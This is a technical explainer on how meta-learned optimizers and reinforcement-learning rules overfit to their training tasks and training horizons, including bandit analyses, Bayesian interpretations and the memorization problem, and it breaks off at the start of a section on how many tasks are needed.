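# How meta-learned learning algorithms overfit to their training tasks and training length

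## What a learned learning algorithm is, and two ways it can overfit

Meta-learning uses machine learning to build a learning algorithm. Ordinary training adjusts a neural network's parameters, the numbers that determine what it computes, in small steps to reduce the loss, a measure of error. People usually write the rule that sets each step by hand. The simplest such rule is gradient descent, which computes the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and moves the parameters the opposite way. Adam, the most familiar refinement, also uses past gradients and adapts the size of the step. In meta-learning, a second network replaces some or all of the handwritten rule, giving a learned rule. The second network trains many other networks, and a further training process adjusts it based on how well they perform.

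An ordinary network overfits when it fits its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. A learned rule's training examples are whole training runs, each with a task and a length, and the rule can overfit to either. Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026) write in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* that current meta-training is biased toward short runs on particular tasks, and that this often leaves learned rules unable to compete with hand-designed ones.

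### The inner loop and the outer loop

Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, meta-trained a rule to train a small network that recognizes handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The digit network is the learner. It has one hidden layer of 20 units, and $\theta$ stands for its parameters. The rule is an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a memory from one step to the next, and $\phi$ stands for its parameters, the meta-parameters. At each step the learner processes 128 images and computes the gradient of its loss $f$. The LSTM reads that gradient and outputs a change to the learner's parameters:

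$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + g_t(\nabla f(\theta_t), \phi)$$

One small LSTM updates every parameter of the learner, with a separate memory for each. The inner loop is a single run of 100 steps, meant to improve $\theta$.

The outer loop adds up the learner's losses over the run, calculates how small changes in $\phi$ would affect the total, and adjusts $\phi$ to reduce it. Then a new learner starts from new random parameters. After many such runs, the LSTM trained digit networks better than Adam and several other hand-designed optimizers, even though the team had tuned those optimizers' learning rates (the overall size of their steps).

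The general form needs two more ingredients. The task distribution $p(\tau)$ is the set of tasks, with their probabilities, from which meta-training draws its practice runs. The horizon $N$ is the number of steps in one inner run. If $S_\tau(\theta_N)$ measures how well the learner does on task $\tau$ after $N$ steps, then meta-training looks for the $\phi$ that maximizes

$$F(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p(\tau)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta_0}\big[\,S_\tau(\theta_N)\,\big]$$

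$F$ is the expected result after $N$ steps, averaged over sampled tasks and over the learner's random starting parameters $\theta_0$. For a classifier, $S$ can be the negative of the loss. $F$ depends on both $p$ and $N$, so a rule that maximizes $F$ may do anything on a task that has zero probability under $p$, or at step $N+1$.

Many teams score the whole run instead of only its end. Andrychowicz's group did so because scoring only the last step gives the outer loop no information from earlier in the run. The choice also affects how the trained rule behaves. In *Celo2*, Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) compared their optimizer Celo2, meta-trained on the average loss of a run, with VeLO, an earlier optimizer meta-trained on the final loss with far more compute. In a 50,000-step image-classification run, Celo2 reached VeLO's final loss in about half the steps. VeLO took a more irregular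 path, which the researchers attributed to meta-training on only the final loss.

### Three kinds of learned rule

The LSTM that trained digit networks is a learned optimizer, which takes in gradients and outputs parameter updates. A person still chooses the loss that produces the gradients.

Learned reinforcement-learning objectives replace that choice. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, which returns a new state and a numerical reward after each action. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent's return is the sum of its rewards, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ usually makes later rewards count for less. Training aims to raise the expected return, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm specifies how to update the policy from the agent's experience.

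*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) meta-trained that specification and called the result Learned Policy Gradient. An LSTM reads backward through a stretch of the agent's experience, which includes rewards, ends of episodes, the probabilities of the actions taken, and a list of 30 numbers that the agent outputs alongside its policy. It then produces targets for the policy and for those numbers, and gradient ascent moves $\theta$ toward them. The team did not specify what the 30 numbers should mean, but over meta-training the numbers came to encode something close to a prediction of future reward, which hand-designed algorithms commonly train the agent to make. Meta-training used only toy environments, mostly small grid worlds, yet agents trained with the finished rule exceeded human scores on 14 Atari games.

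In-context learners have no separate learner. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) trains a recurrent network whose weights stay fixed while it learns a new task. At every step, the network receives the new state, its last action, the reward and a flag for the end of the episode. Its hidden state, the activations that serve as its memory, carries over between episodes of one task and resets before the next task. The review *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates slow learning in the weights from fast adaptation in the hidden state. In the notation above, the weights are $\phi$ and the hidden state plays the role of $\theta$. The horizon is the agent's time with one task, which *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) calls a lifetime or trial.

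Duan's team tested the network on bandit problems, in which a player repeatedly picks one of several slot-machine arms with unknown odds. With 5 arms and 10 pulls, its average reward was 6.7, against 6.6 for the Gittins index, a classical method that is optimal for an endless version of the game with discounted rewards. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, it did worse than the index, averaging 438.9 against 463.7. The same architecture matched the Gittins index when the team trained it to imitate that method, so the network could represent a better rule than the one the outer loop had found.

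### How the outer loop finds a better rule

To improve $\phi$, the outer loop needs an estimate of how a small change in it would alter the result of a run. Meta-gradients supply one by calculus. The meta-parameters affect the first update, the first update affects the gradient at the next step, and so on down the run. Differentiating the update rule gives

$$\frac{d\theta_{t+1}}{d\phi} = \frac{\partial g_t}{\partial \phi} + \left(I + \frac{\partial g_t}{\partial \theta_t}\right)\frac{d\theta_t}{d\phi}$$

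where $I$ is the identity matrix. (A rule with a memory of its own adds a further path.) The term $\partial g_t / \partial \phi$ is the direct effect of $\phi$ on the present update, and the rest is what the learner has inherited from all the updates before. Over a long run the factor in brackets multiplies itself again and again, so the derivative can explode or shrink to nothing. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing such derivatives, also has to store the intermediate steps, and memory runs out.

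The usual remedy is truncation. The outer loop cuts the run into windows of $K$ steps and tracks the effects of each update only within its window. The horizon $N$ is the full number of updates in the run, so it determines how late in a learner's training the rule is still trained. The window $K$ limits how far ahead the outer loop can track an update's effects. Papers differ in notation, and *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Jackson, Lu and colleagues, 2024) uses $K$ for the full number of updates and $k$ for the window. In the digit experiment, $N$ was 100 and $K$ was 20, so the rule was trained on learners at step 90, but an update at step 10 got no credit for an improvement it caused at step 90. *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2018) showed that this biases the rule toward steps that are too small.

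Evolution strategies avoid differentiating through the run. They add random noise $\epsilon$, scaled by a small number $\sigma$, to the meta-parameters, let the altered rule train a learner, and record the score. After many trials they move $\phi$ toward the perturbations that scored well:

$$\nabla_\phi\, \mathbb{E}_\epsilon\big[F(\phi + \sigma\epsilon)\big] = \mathbb{E}_\epsilon\left[\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\,F(\phi + \sigma\epsilon)\right]$$

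Strictly, this is the gradient of a slightly smoothed version of $F$. One perturbation may score higher than another only because it drew an easier task. Jackson's team therefore tests each perturbation and its mirror image, $\phi + \sigma\epsilon$ and $\phi - \sigma\epsilon$, on the same sampled task and records only which did better. Memory use does not grow with the length of the run, so the score can be the agent's return at the end of its lifetime.

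In its plain form, the method needs a lot of computation because it changes $\phi$ only once per complete run. VeLO, which was meta-trained this way, took 4,000 TPU-months (a TPU is a Google chip for machine learning). A variant called persistent evolution strategies works in windows but keeps a running sum of the perturbations applied since the run began, so later results still count for or against earlier changes. This removes the bias that truncation would otherwise cause. Moudgil and colleagues used this variant with runs of 100 to 2,000 steps and $K = 50$, and finished meta-training in 4.5 GPU-hours, though other parts of their recipe also reduced the computation. Meta-gradients and evolution strategies both remain in use. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) meta-trained Learned Policy Gradient with meta-gradients and their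 other neural-network rules with evolution strategies.

### Three failures called overfitting

The word "overfitting" covers three different failures of a learned rule, and they need different cures.

One way a learned learning algorithm can overfit is by meta-training on too few tasks. $F$ is an average over the whole task distribution, but meta-training may draw only a few tasks from it. Beck and colleagues illustrate meta-learning with a robot cook that must adapt to each new kitchen. If the robot practised in only four kitchens, it might memorize where the pots are in those four and then fail in a fifth kitchen of the same kind. This is ordinary overfitting, and training in more kitchens would fix it. Andrychowicz and colleagues guarded against it by checking the learned rule at intervals during meta-training, keeping the version with the best validation loss, and reporting its results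 on newly sampled problems.

Even unlimited samples from the task distribution don't prevent a learned optimizer from specializing to it. The optimizer meta-trained on the digit network, whose units used a smooth sigmoid function, failed when the team switched the units to ReLU, a function with a sharp corner at zero. Changing the network's size mattered much less, and the same optimizer still beat the hand-designed ones on a network with 40 hidden units and on one with two hidden layers. The team attributed the failure to ReLU changing the dynamics of learning too much. Meta-training had been very narrow, since its runs differed only in the starting parameters and the random choice of images.

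Meta-training on a broader set of tasks helps, but VeLO's results suggest that it isn't enough. Its makers meta-trained it on a large and diverse set of tasks, yet according to Moudgil's team it still failed to generalize to tasks beyond 600 million parameters. On Atari games it stalled at a much lower return than well-tuned Adam. Moudgil's team built a competing optimizer, so their claims call for some caution, although they point to a similar reinforcement-learning result in VeLO's own paper.

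Whether specialization is a failure depends on what the rule is for. Oh and colleagues found that Learned Policy Gradient beat A2C, a standard hand-designed algorithm, on most of its training environments but trailed it on Atari overall. They suggest that such a rule might be the better choice for someone who cares about one class of problems. Specialization is still a defect in a rule meant to be general-purpose.

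A learned algorithm can also specialize to its horizon, the length of the runs it practised on. An optimizer that lowers the loss steadily over the 2,000 steps it practised may drive it back up when the run continues to 50,000. Shorter runs can cause failures too, because a rule that spends the first half of a long run exploring will have made little progress if the run stops there. Jackson and colleagues write that a general-purpose rule must avoid overfitting to the horizon as well as to the task distribution. For learned optimizers, Huang and colleagues attribute part of the problem to starting each practice run from a new random learner, which gives the early steps a disproportionate share of the practice. The late steps get the least, even though errors accumulate along the run and the learner is most likely to go wrong there.

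Horizon failure is common but not inevitable. The digit optimizer stayed ahead of its rivals when the run continued to 200 steps, twice its training length. Celo2 remained stable for 50,000 steps, 25 times its longest practice run. But people chose Celo2's learning rate and gave it a standard schedule that reduces the step size toward the end of the run, so the part of the algorithm most closely tied to run length was never meta-trained. Its predecessor, Celo, learned its own schedule, and Moudgil's team blames that schedule for Celo's failure on large tasks. *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026) reports the widest gap, with an optimizer meta-trained on 160 steps successfully training unfamiliar language models for 100,000.

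## Why the best rule depends on the tasks and the time allowed

A learned rule that fails at a new horizon may still be the best possible rule for the horizon it was trained on. Lange and Sprekeler (2020) showed this in *Learning Not to Learn* with a problem small enough to solve on paper. They asked when meta-training should produce a rule that learns from experience and when it should produce fixed behaviour that ignores experience. The answer depended on how much the tasks differ, how long an agent needs to identify its task, and how much time it then has left to use what it learned.

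### A bandit with one unknown arm

The task is a bandit with two arms. One arm always pays 0. The other pays a random reward $r$ around a mean $\mu$, which stays the same for the agent's whole lifetime of $T$ pulls ($T$ is the horizon, written $N$ above). Each new lifetime brings a new $\mu$:

$$\mu \sim \mathcal{N}(-1, \sigma_p^2), \qquad r \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \sigma_l^2)$$

The unknown arm loses 1 per pull on average. The spread $\sigma_p$ sets how much the tasks differ. When it is small, the unknown arm is almost always worse, but as it grows, the probability that the arm is worse falls towards one half. The noise $\sigma_l$ sets how many pulls an agent needs to estimate $\mu$, and Lange and Sprekeler use it to measure how hard a task is to learn.

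They assume that the agent pulls the unknown arm $n$ times, estimates $\mu$, and spends the remaining $T-n$ pulls on whichever arm looks better. The exploratory pulls cost $n$ on average. After that the agent earns $\mu$ per pull if its estimate $\hat\mu$ is above zero, and nothing otherwise. The expected return is therefore

$$R(n) = -n + (T-n)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mu \cdot \mathbf{1}(\hat\mu > 0)\big]$$

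where $\mathbf{1}(\hat\mu>0)$ equals 1 when the estimate is positive and 0 when it is not. The estimate combines the prior mean of $-1$ with the average observed reward $\bar r$, and weights each by its precision:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{-1/\sigma_p^2 + n\bar r/\sigma_l^2}{1/\sigma_p^2 + n/\sigma_l^2}$$

Lange and Sprekeler evaluate the expectation numerically, but it also has a closed form. Because $\hat\mu$ is the mean of $\mu$ given the observed rewards, $\hat\mu$ can stand in for $\mu$ inside the expectation. Before the first pull, $\hat\mu$ is itself a normal random variable with mean $-1$ and standard deviation $s_n = \sigma_p^2/\sqrt{\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_l^2/n}$. For $n \geq 1$ this gives

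$$R(n) = -n + (T-n)\Big[s_n\,\phi(1/s_n) - \Phi(-1/s_n)\Big]$$

Here $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the distribution function of the standard normal, and $\phi$ has nothing to do with the meta-parameters. The quantity $s_n$ measures how far $n$ pulls are likely to move the estimate, and the bracket is the average gain on each later pull. (The paper's appendix gives $\hat\mu$ the posterior variance of $\mu$, which is larger than the variance of the estimate itself, so the border it plots may lie somewhat off the one this formula implies.)

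### The noise-free case

Without noise, one pull reveals $\mu$ exactly and a second exploratory pull has no value. Exploring costs 1 on average, and each of the other $T-1$ pulls then earns $\mu$ or 0, whichever is larger. An agent that never explores earns 0. Exploring therefore pays when

$$(T-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\max(\mu,0)] > 1, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\max(\mu,0)] = \sigma_p\,\phi(1/\sigma_p) - \Phi(-1/\sigma_p)$$

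The figures below are an illustration calculated from this formula. They are not results from Lange and Sprekeler's paper.

| Spread $\sigma_p$ | Chance that the unknown arm is better | Average gain per later pull | Shortest lifetime in which exploring pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.0042 | 237 |
| 1 | 15.9% | 0.0833 | 14 |
| 2 | 30.9% | 0.3956 | 4 |

Halving the spread from 1 to 0.5 makes the necessary lifetime about 17 times longer, because good arms become both rarer and less good.

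With the spread fixed at 1, the best rule for a lifetime of 10 pulls ($T=10$) never tries the unknown arm and earns 0. The best rule for $T=100$ tries it once and has expected earnings of $-1 + 99 \times 0.0833 = 7.25$. Swapping the two rules lowers expected earnings from 0 to $-0.25$ over 10 pulls and from 7.25 to 0 over 100 pulls.

The second mistake loses 29 times as much reward as the first, and its loss grows with the lifetime. In this noise-free example, the exploring rule never loses more than 1 on average, however short the lifetime, because it explores for only a single trial. The other rule loses another 0.0833 with each additional pull, because it never collects the one observation that would change its choice.

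The advantage of exploring would also be easy to miss in a quick check. At $T=100$, the exploring rule does worse than the habit in 84% of tasks, because the unknown arm is usually bad. All of its advantage comes from the other 16%, where it gains about half a point per pull for the rest of the run.

### Why the border is sharp

The best number of exploratory pulls does not shrink gradually as noise makes exploring less worthwhile. The next table, also an illustration, gives $R(n)$ for $\sigma_p = 1$ and $T = 100$ at three noise levels.

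| Noise $\sigma_l$ | No pulls | 1 pull | 2 pulls | 3 pulls | 4 pulls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 1.49 | 2.27 | 2.17 | 1.68 |
| 1.5 | 0 | −0.22 | 0.17 | 0.18 | −0.11 |
| 1.6 | 0 | −0.40 | −0.14 | −0.16 | −0.44 |

The best number of exploratory pulls is three at a noise level of 1.5 and zero at 1.6. One or two pulls are worse than either three or none, because a single noisy reward rarely outweighs the prior belief that the arm loses money. The agent bears the cost of the pull, but the result usually doesn't change what it does next. Several pulls together can outweigh the prior, but they cost more, and above a certain noise level no number of pulls earns back its cost within the agent's lifetime.

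Lange and Sprekeler find such a border across the whole range of $\sigma_p$ and $\sigma_l$, and it moves as $T$ grows, so that learning becomes the best policy for more kinds of task. They conclude that a fixed habit is right when the same action is best in nearly every task and, less obviously, when adapting would bring a large benefit but the agent could not adapt in time to gain from it.

The calculation of the border fixes $n$ in advance, but a cleverer agent could give up after one terrible reward and avoid losing more on the other pulls. The region in which learning is the better strategy is therefore at least as large as the formula implies. The best behaviour changes abruptly at the border, but the two strategies earn the same return there, so a rule that lands just on the wrong side loses almost nothing (0.18 in the middle row of the table). The large losses come from using a rule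 far from the conditions it was best for, as with the rules for 10 and 100 pulls.

### What trained networks do

To check whether meta-training finds these optimal rules, Lange and Sprekeler trained RL² agents, the recurrent networks described above, across a grid of values for $\sigma_p$ and $\sigma_l$ and for several lifetimes. Each network was an LSTM with 48 units that received its last action, its last reward, and a clock reading that showed how far the episode had run. The outer loop trained it for 30,000 episodes with a standard actor-critic algorithm, which improves a policy using a second output that predicts future reward.

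The researchers then tested each network on bandits whose unknown arm had a mean of $-1$, so that every pull of it counted as exploration. As the theory predicts, some networks tried the unknown arm for a while and then stopped, and others never tried it. The border between these two groups also moved with the lifetime in the predicted direction.

The two groups also differed in what their hidden states recorded. In a network from the learning region, the hidden state settled in one of two places, depending on which arm was better. In a network from the other region, it settled in the same place whichever arm was better, so it did not record which task the network was in. Such a network chose the safe arm even when the unknown one was better.

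Near the border, the strategy a network learned also depended on chance. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks that differed only in their random starting weights, with a lifetime of 100 and task settings just inside the region where learning is best. Some of the networks explored, to widely varying degrees, and the others never pulled the unknown arm. Further from the border, all 1,000 adopted a similar strategy. This may be because, as the table above shows, there are two good strategies near the border with a worse one in between, so an outer loop that improves a policy in small steps can stop at either. Since a better rule existed for the same tasks and lifetime, the networks that never explored were a failure of training, not examples of the optimal behavior described by the Bayesian theory.

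Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, explain how such a failure arises. Early in meta-training, an agent is bad at using what it discovers, and may not return to the best arm after finding it. Exploration therefore lowers its reward with no later gain, so the outer loop trains it to explore less. Once it stops exploring, it gets no practice in using discoveries, and further training can't fix the problem.

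Norman and Clune tested this on a bandit in which the first arm always gives a reward of 0.5 and the other arms average 0, though the best of them usually gives more than 0.5. Four of five RL² runs learned to pull only the guaranteed arm and scored 50 in 100 pulls. Thompson sampling, a classical bandit method, averaged 123.3. RL² did well when they cut the guaranteed reward to 0, so that trying other arms no longer meant giving it up. In a simulated maze where untested rewards were more often harmful than helpful, RL² agents learned to spin on the spot and scored zero in every evaluation.

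Norman and Clune's remedy trains one policy to explore and another to exploit, then combines them. The exploring policy is credited with the reward the exploiting policy gets later, so poor early results no longer discourage exploration. This method scored 127.7 on the bandit. The number of exploratory episodes depends on the length of the whole sequence, and Norman and Clune choose it by trial after training, without retraining the networks.

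### Three strategies in one grid world

Lange and Sprekeler also used a 6-by-6 grid, because the choice between exploring and not exploring might be specific to bandits. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and can't see the rewards. A small reward is always in the same place, a medium one is in one of five places, and a large one is in one of eleven places along the far edges. Whenever the agent reaches a reward, it returns to the start. The rewards stay where they are until the lifetime ends, so the agent can search on its first trips and later walk straight to what it found.

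The training lifetime determined which of three strategies emerged. Agents with a short lifetime walked repeatedly to the small, certain reward. With more time, agents searched for the medium reward, and with the longest lifetimes they searched for the large one. After finding the large reward, the long-lifetime agents returned to it by a shorter path. When too little time remained in the run for another trip, they switched to the small reward nearby.

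All three strategies are reasonable for the lifetime at which they were learned, but they perform poorly at others. The researchers tested each agent at lifetimes other than its own and divided its return by the number of test steps. This average fell as the difference between training and test lifetimes grew, whether the test was longer or shorter than training. An agent trained on short lifetimes keeps collecting small rewards for 100 steps, and one trained on long lifetimes is still searching when a short test ends.

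Strategy may not explain the whole fall. The agents' clock input runs from $-1$ to 1 over a training lifetime. In a longer test, it must either run more slowly than in training or go past 1, and in both cases the network receives inputs it was not trained on. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of these inputs from the effect of strategy. Still, the agents trained on short lifetimes kept to the small reward when the researchers tested them for 100 steps, which fits a learned strategy better than disruption from unfamiliar clock inputs.

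### The training distribution becomes the prior

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives a general explanation of why networks trained as in-context learners agree with the Bayesian calculation. The simplest case is prediction. Meta-training draws a task $\tau$ from the distribution $p(\tau)$, and the task generates a sequence of observations. At each step the network takes the past observations $x_{<t}$ as input and assigns a probability to every possible next observation. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the observation that came next.

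The network never sees $\tau$. Two different tasks can produce the same history, and the network has to give one answer for both. The answer with the smallest average loss is a compromise between the tasks' own predictions, weighted by how probable each task is in light of the history:

$$\pi^*(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_\tau p(\tau \mid x_{<t})\, P(x_t \mid \tau, x_{<t})$$

The weights $p(\tau \mid x_{<t})$ come from Bayes' rule, with the task distribution $p(\tau)$ as the prior. A network that minimizes its average loss on histories from tasks drawn from $p(\tau)$ behaves as if it applied Bayes' rule, even though nobody programmed it to. The learned rule therefore treats any new task as if it came from the same distribution.

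Suppose, for example, that each training task is a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After $h$ heads in $m$ flips, the best estimate of the chance of another head is $(h+1)/(m+2)$, or 0.8 after three heads in a row. If the training coins instead favour tails, with chances of heads that follow a Beta(1,5) distribution, the best estimate is $(h+1)/(m+6)$, or 0.44 after the same three heads. A network trained on the second collection of coins will underestimate heads for a long time when tested on a coin from the first.

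Decisions work the same way, except that actions have consequences later in the run. The best policy maximizes the expected sum of rewards from the present step to step $T$, and rewards after step $T$ count as zero. Ortega and colleagues note that such a policy handles exploration optimally but is "tailored specifically to the given task distribution". It is also tailored to $T$. In a bandit problem, for example, a pull made for information is worth more when many pulls remain. The best prediction of a coin flip does not depend on $T$, because predicting one flip does not affect what can be learned from later ones.

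The theory applies to a network that has minimized its objective, which real training may not achieve. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) compared trained LSTMs with exact Bayesian solutions on 14 problems simple enough to have them. Ten were prediction problems such as the coins, and four were two-armed bandits. They trained ten networks on each problem, with episodes of 20 steps. The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the Bayesian agents, and separate training runs converged on the same behaviour.

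The team also compared the internal states of the LSTM and the Bayesian agent. They trained a small network to translate one agent's state into the other's, then checked whether the translated state still produced the right output. Translation from the LSTM to the Bayesian agent worked very well. The reverse was less reliable, probably because the LSTM stores details that the Bayesian agent discards, such as the order of heads and tails. The LSTMs had still learned to keep the information that the optimal solution needs.

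Mikulik and colleagues also ran the networks for 30 steps, and the good behaviour continued beyond the 20-step episodes used in training. This is limited evidence about horizons, because the tasks did little to favour a strategy specific to 20 steps. The optimal predictions do not depend on episode length, and for the bandits, the paper compared the networks with the Gittins index, which ignores the number of pulls remaining.

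Meta-learned algorithms can fail to match the Bayesian optimum on larger problems, as Duan's team found for RL² on bandits with 50 arms. Ortega and colleagues add that a network's accuracy on sequences longer than those in training depends on how well it generalizes.

The Bayesian result also doesn't fully carry over to learned optimizers and learned reinforcement-learning objectives, because their form is restricted. For example, an optimizer whose only inputs are gradients may be unable to represent the Bayesian solution to its tasks. But the best rule of any given form still depends on the task distribution and the horizon, because both appear in the objective $F$.

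### Whether this is overfitting

Lange and Sprekeler argue that a rule that ignores its task data is optimal for many task distributions, so they do not regard this behaviour "as a bug". Earlier work on another type of meta-learning had treated it as a fault to correct. On their view, "overfitting" is the wrong word for a rule that never explores after being trained on lifetimes of 10, because the rule has specialized correctly.

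The argument is right about where the behaviour comes from. The rule for 10 pulls performs equally well on new and old values of $\mu$, so it has not memorized its training tasks, and training on another million draws from $\mathcal{N}(-1, 1)$ would not change it. Better optimization would even make performance worse at longer lifetimes. At $T=100$, a half-trained network that still occasionally tried the unknown arm, and stayed with it when it gave good rewards, would beat a network perfectly optimized for 10 pulls.

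The argument doesn't justify using the rule on other tasks or training lengths. A Bayes-optimal rule depends on its prior, and in meta-training the prior is rarely anyone's considered belief about the tasks to come. People meta-train on small tasks because they take little compute, and on short runs because long ones exhaust memory and computing time. If a rule is meta-trained at $T=10$ to save compute, its optimality there doesn't justify using it at $T=100$.

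How much a wrong prior costs depends on the horizon. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, worked this out for Thompson sampling, which at each step draws one possible world from its current beliefs and takes the action that would be best in it. Let TV be the total variation distance between the true prior and the wrong one, meaning the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Let $B$ be the largest possible gap between the average rewards of two actions. Over a run of $T$ steps, using the wrong prior changes the expected total reward by at most

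$$2\,T^2 \cdot \mathrm{TV} \cdot B$$

One factor of $T$ arises because the wrong prior can change an action at every step, and the other because a changed action can alter everything that follows. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that the loss does grow this way in the worst case, up to a constant factor.

They describe the result as graceful degradation, which is accurate for small errors. But the loss over a run of $T$ steps can never exceed $TB$, so the bound is informative only when the total variation distance between the priors is below $1/(2T)$. For a run of 100 steps, the probabilities that the two priors assign to any event must differ by less than half a percentage point. The gap between a set of toy training tasks and the problems people care about is surely much larger.

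Their guarantee also requires a rule whose behaviour changes smoothly with its beliefs. They give the counterexample of an agent that always pulls a certain arm if its prior gives that arm any chance of being best, so a tiny change in the prior can completely change what the agent does. An optimal policy for Lange and Sprekeler's bandit can also change its behaviour abruptly at the border, but the loss in return there is small, as the table showed.

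If the prior gives the truth even a small probability, a Bayesian agent will eventually gather enough evidence to correct itself, so long runs are sometimes said to make the prior unimportant. Simchowitz and colleagues point out that this is little help in the short runs typical of meta-learning. It also doesn't help the rule for 10 pulls, however long the run. That rule's prior allows for every possible value of $\mu$, including the true one, but the rule was chosen as if only 10 pulls were coming, so it never gathers evidence. An agent that reconsidered the decision for the actual lifetime would explore. The bound above does not cover this mismatch of horizons because it compares two priors over the same $T$.

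"Correct specialization" implies a trade-off in which the rule does worse at other horizons in order to do better at its own, so the defence doesn't cover failures that involve no such trade-off. The bandit does involve one, since an agent can't both skip the exploratory pull and benefit from it. So does an optimizer that shrinks its steps to almost nothing by step 2,000, which improves the result at that step but wastes the rest of a longer run.

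When an optimizer sends the loss back up after step 2,000, its good performance before then usually doesn't depend on the later failure. Another rule could match it up to step 2,000 and remain stable afterwards, and the objective would score the two equally because it only measures the first 2,000 steps. Meta-training happened to find the unstable one. This resembles ordinary overfitting, in which many functions fit the training data and training produces one that does poorly on other data.

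The remedy depends on whether there is a real trade-off between the two horizons. If there is, no single fixed strategy can be best at both. The options are to change the tasks or lifetimes used in meta-training and accept a compromise, or to give the rule the lifetime as an input so that its strategy can depend on it. If there is no trade-off, restricting the rule's form may remove the failure without hurting performance at the training horizon. Testing a rule at several horizons shows whether it fails, but doesn't by itself show whether there is a trade-off. That requires a second rule, meta-trained at the other horizon. If the second rule performs as well as the first at the horizon the first was trained on, the first rule's failure was avoidable.

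## Choosing the training tasks

The first decision in meta-training is which tasks to train the learning rule on. A network can score well on some sets of tasks by memorising the answers, so it never learns how to learn. Other sets are too small or too uniform, so a rule trained on them works only on very similar tasks.

### Tasks that a network can memorize

*Meta-Learning without Memorization* (Yin, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term "memorization problem" for networks that store answers. In the paper's setting, each task consists of a few solved examples, $D$, and a test input, $x^*$, whose answer, $y^*$, the network must predict. The network is meant to infer the task from $D$. If $x^*$ already identifies the task, the network can store a solution for every training task in its weights and ignore $D$.

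A small change to a set of tasks can make this possible. In one experiment, every task is a sine wave, $y = A\sin(u)$ plus a little noise, and the amplitude $A$ is one of 20 values between 0.1 and 4. The network is given a few points from the wave and must predict $y$ at a new $u$. At $u = \pi/2$, for example, the right answer is $A$, which differs from task to task, so the network has to estimate $A$ from the points. Yin and colleagues added a code to the input that identifies the wave's amplitude. With the code, the network can store the 20 amplitudes and look up the right one instead of estimating it.

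The experiment used two meta-learning methods. MAML learns starting parameters from which a few steps of gradient descent on the examples should solve a task. A conditional neural process compresses the examples into a summary, and a second network predicts the output from the summary and the test input. Both methods easily solved the version without the code. With the code, both learned to ignore the examples and did badly on waves with new amplitudes and random codes.

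In classification, the usual protection is to shuffle the labels between tasks. Suppose each task has pictures of five kinds of animal, numbered 1 to 5. If cats are always number 1, the network can learn to recognize cats and never use the examples. Shuffling might make cats number 1 in one task and number 4 in another, so the network needs the examples to find the right number. Yin and colleagues call tasks with shuffled labels mutually exclusive, because no single function solves all of them. When they fixed the labels in Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, MAML got 7.8% right in a test with 20 characters and one example of each, where guessing would get 5%.

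Shuffling isn't always possible. A system that suggests drugs from a patient's symptoms and medical history can't be trained on random pairings of symptoms and drugs. The team's main experiment had the same difficulty. Each task was one object, and the network had to estimate from a picture how far the object had turned from a reference orientation. A picture of a new object doesn't show its reference orientation, so the network needs the task's examples to infer it. But with only 50 training objects, the network could memorize each one's reference orientation. Such a network can still do well on new pictures of those 50 objects, so only a test on new objects reveals the memorization.

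Formally, memorization is complete when

$$I(\hat y^*; D \mid x^*, \phi) = 0$$

where $\hat y^*$ is the prediction and $I$ is mutual information. It is zero when, for a given test input and given meta-parameters, the examples have no effect on the prediction. This does harm only if the true answer does depend on the examples.

Better optimization doesn't cure memorization. In the experiment with rotated objects, the networks that memorized had lower training error than those that used the examples. The problem was the small sample of tasks, since ignoring the examples was the best strategy for those 50 objects. Lange and Sprekeler's defence of rules that ignore their data therefore applies here too.

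Yin and colleagues responded by making memorization expensive. They replaced each penalized weight with a normal distribution that has a learned mean and spread, and added a penalty to the loss:

$$\text{loss} + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathcal{N}(\phi_\mu, \phi_\sigma)\,\big\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big)$$

The KL divergence measures how far the weights' distribution is from standard normal noise, which contains no information about the tasks. Storing 50 orientations requires precise weights, which raises the penalty. The penalty leaves out the weights that process the examples, so the network can take the same information from the examples without raising the penalty.

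On new objects, the penalty cut MAML's mean squared error from 5.39 to 2.26 and the conditional neural process's from 8.48 to 2.89. Ordinary weight decay, which shrinks all the weights, lowered the conditional neural process's error only to 6.86. On Omniglot with fixed labels, the penalty raised MAML's accuracy from 7.8% to 83.3%.

The gain was smaller on photographs. In a test with five classes and one example of each, the penalized version of MAML scored 43.6% and plain MAML 26.3%, but a simple nearest-neighbour method scored 41.1%. The strength $\beta$ also needs tuning, because too strong a penalty leaves too little information in the weights to do the task. The team's other remedy limited the information that passes from the test input to the prediction, but it sometimes failed. They suspect that the network worked out the answer first and passed only that through the bottleneck. Pan,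 Rajak and Shrivastava (2021), in *Meta-Regularization by Enforcing Mutual-Exclusiveness*, proposed another penalty for tasks whose labels are fixed.

### How many tasks are enough

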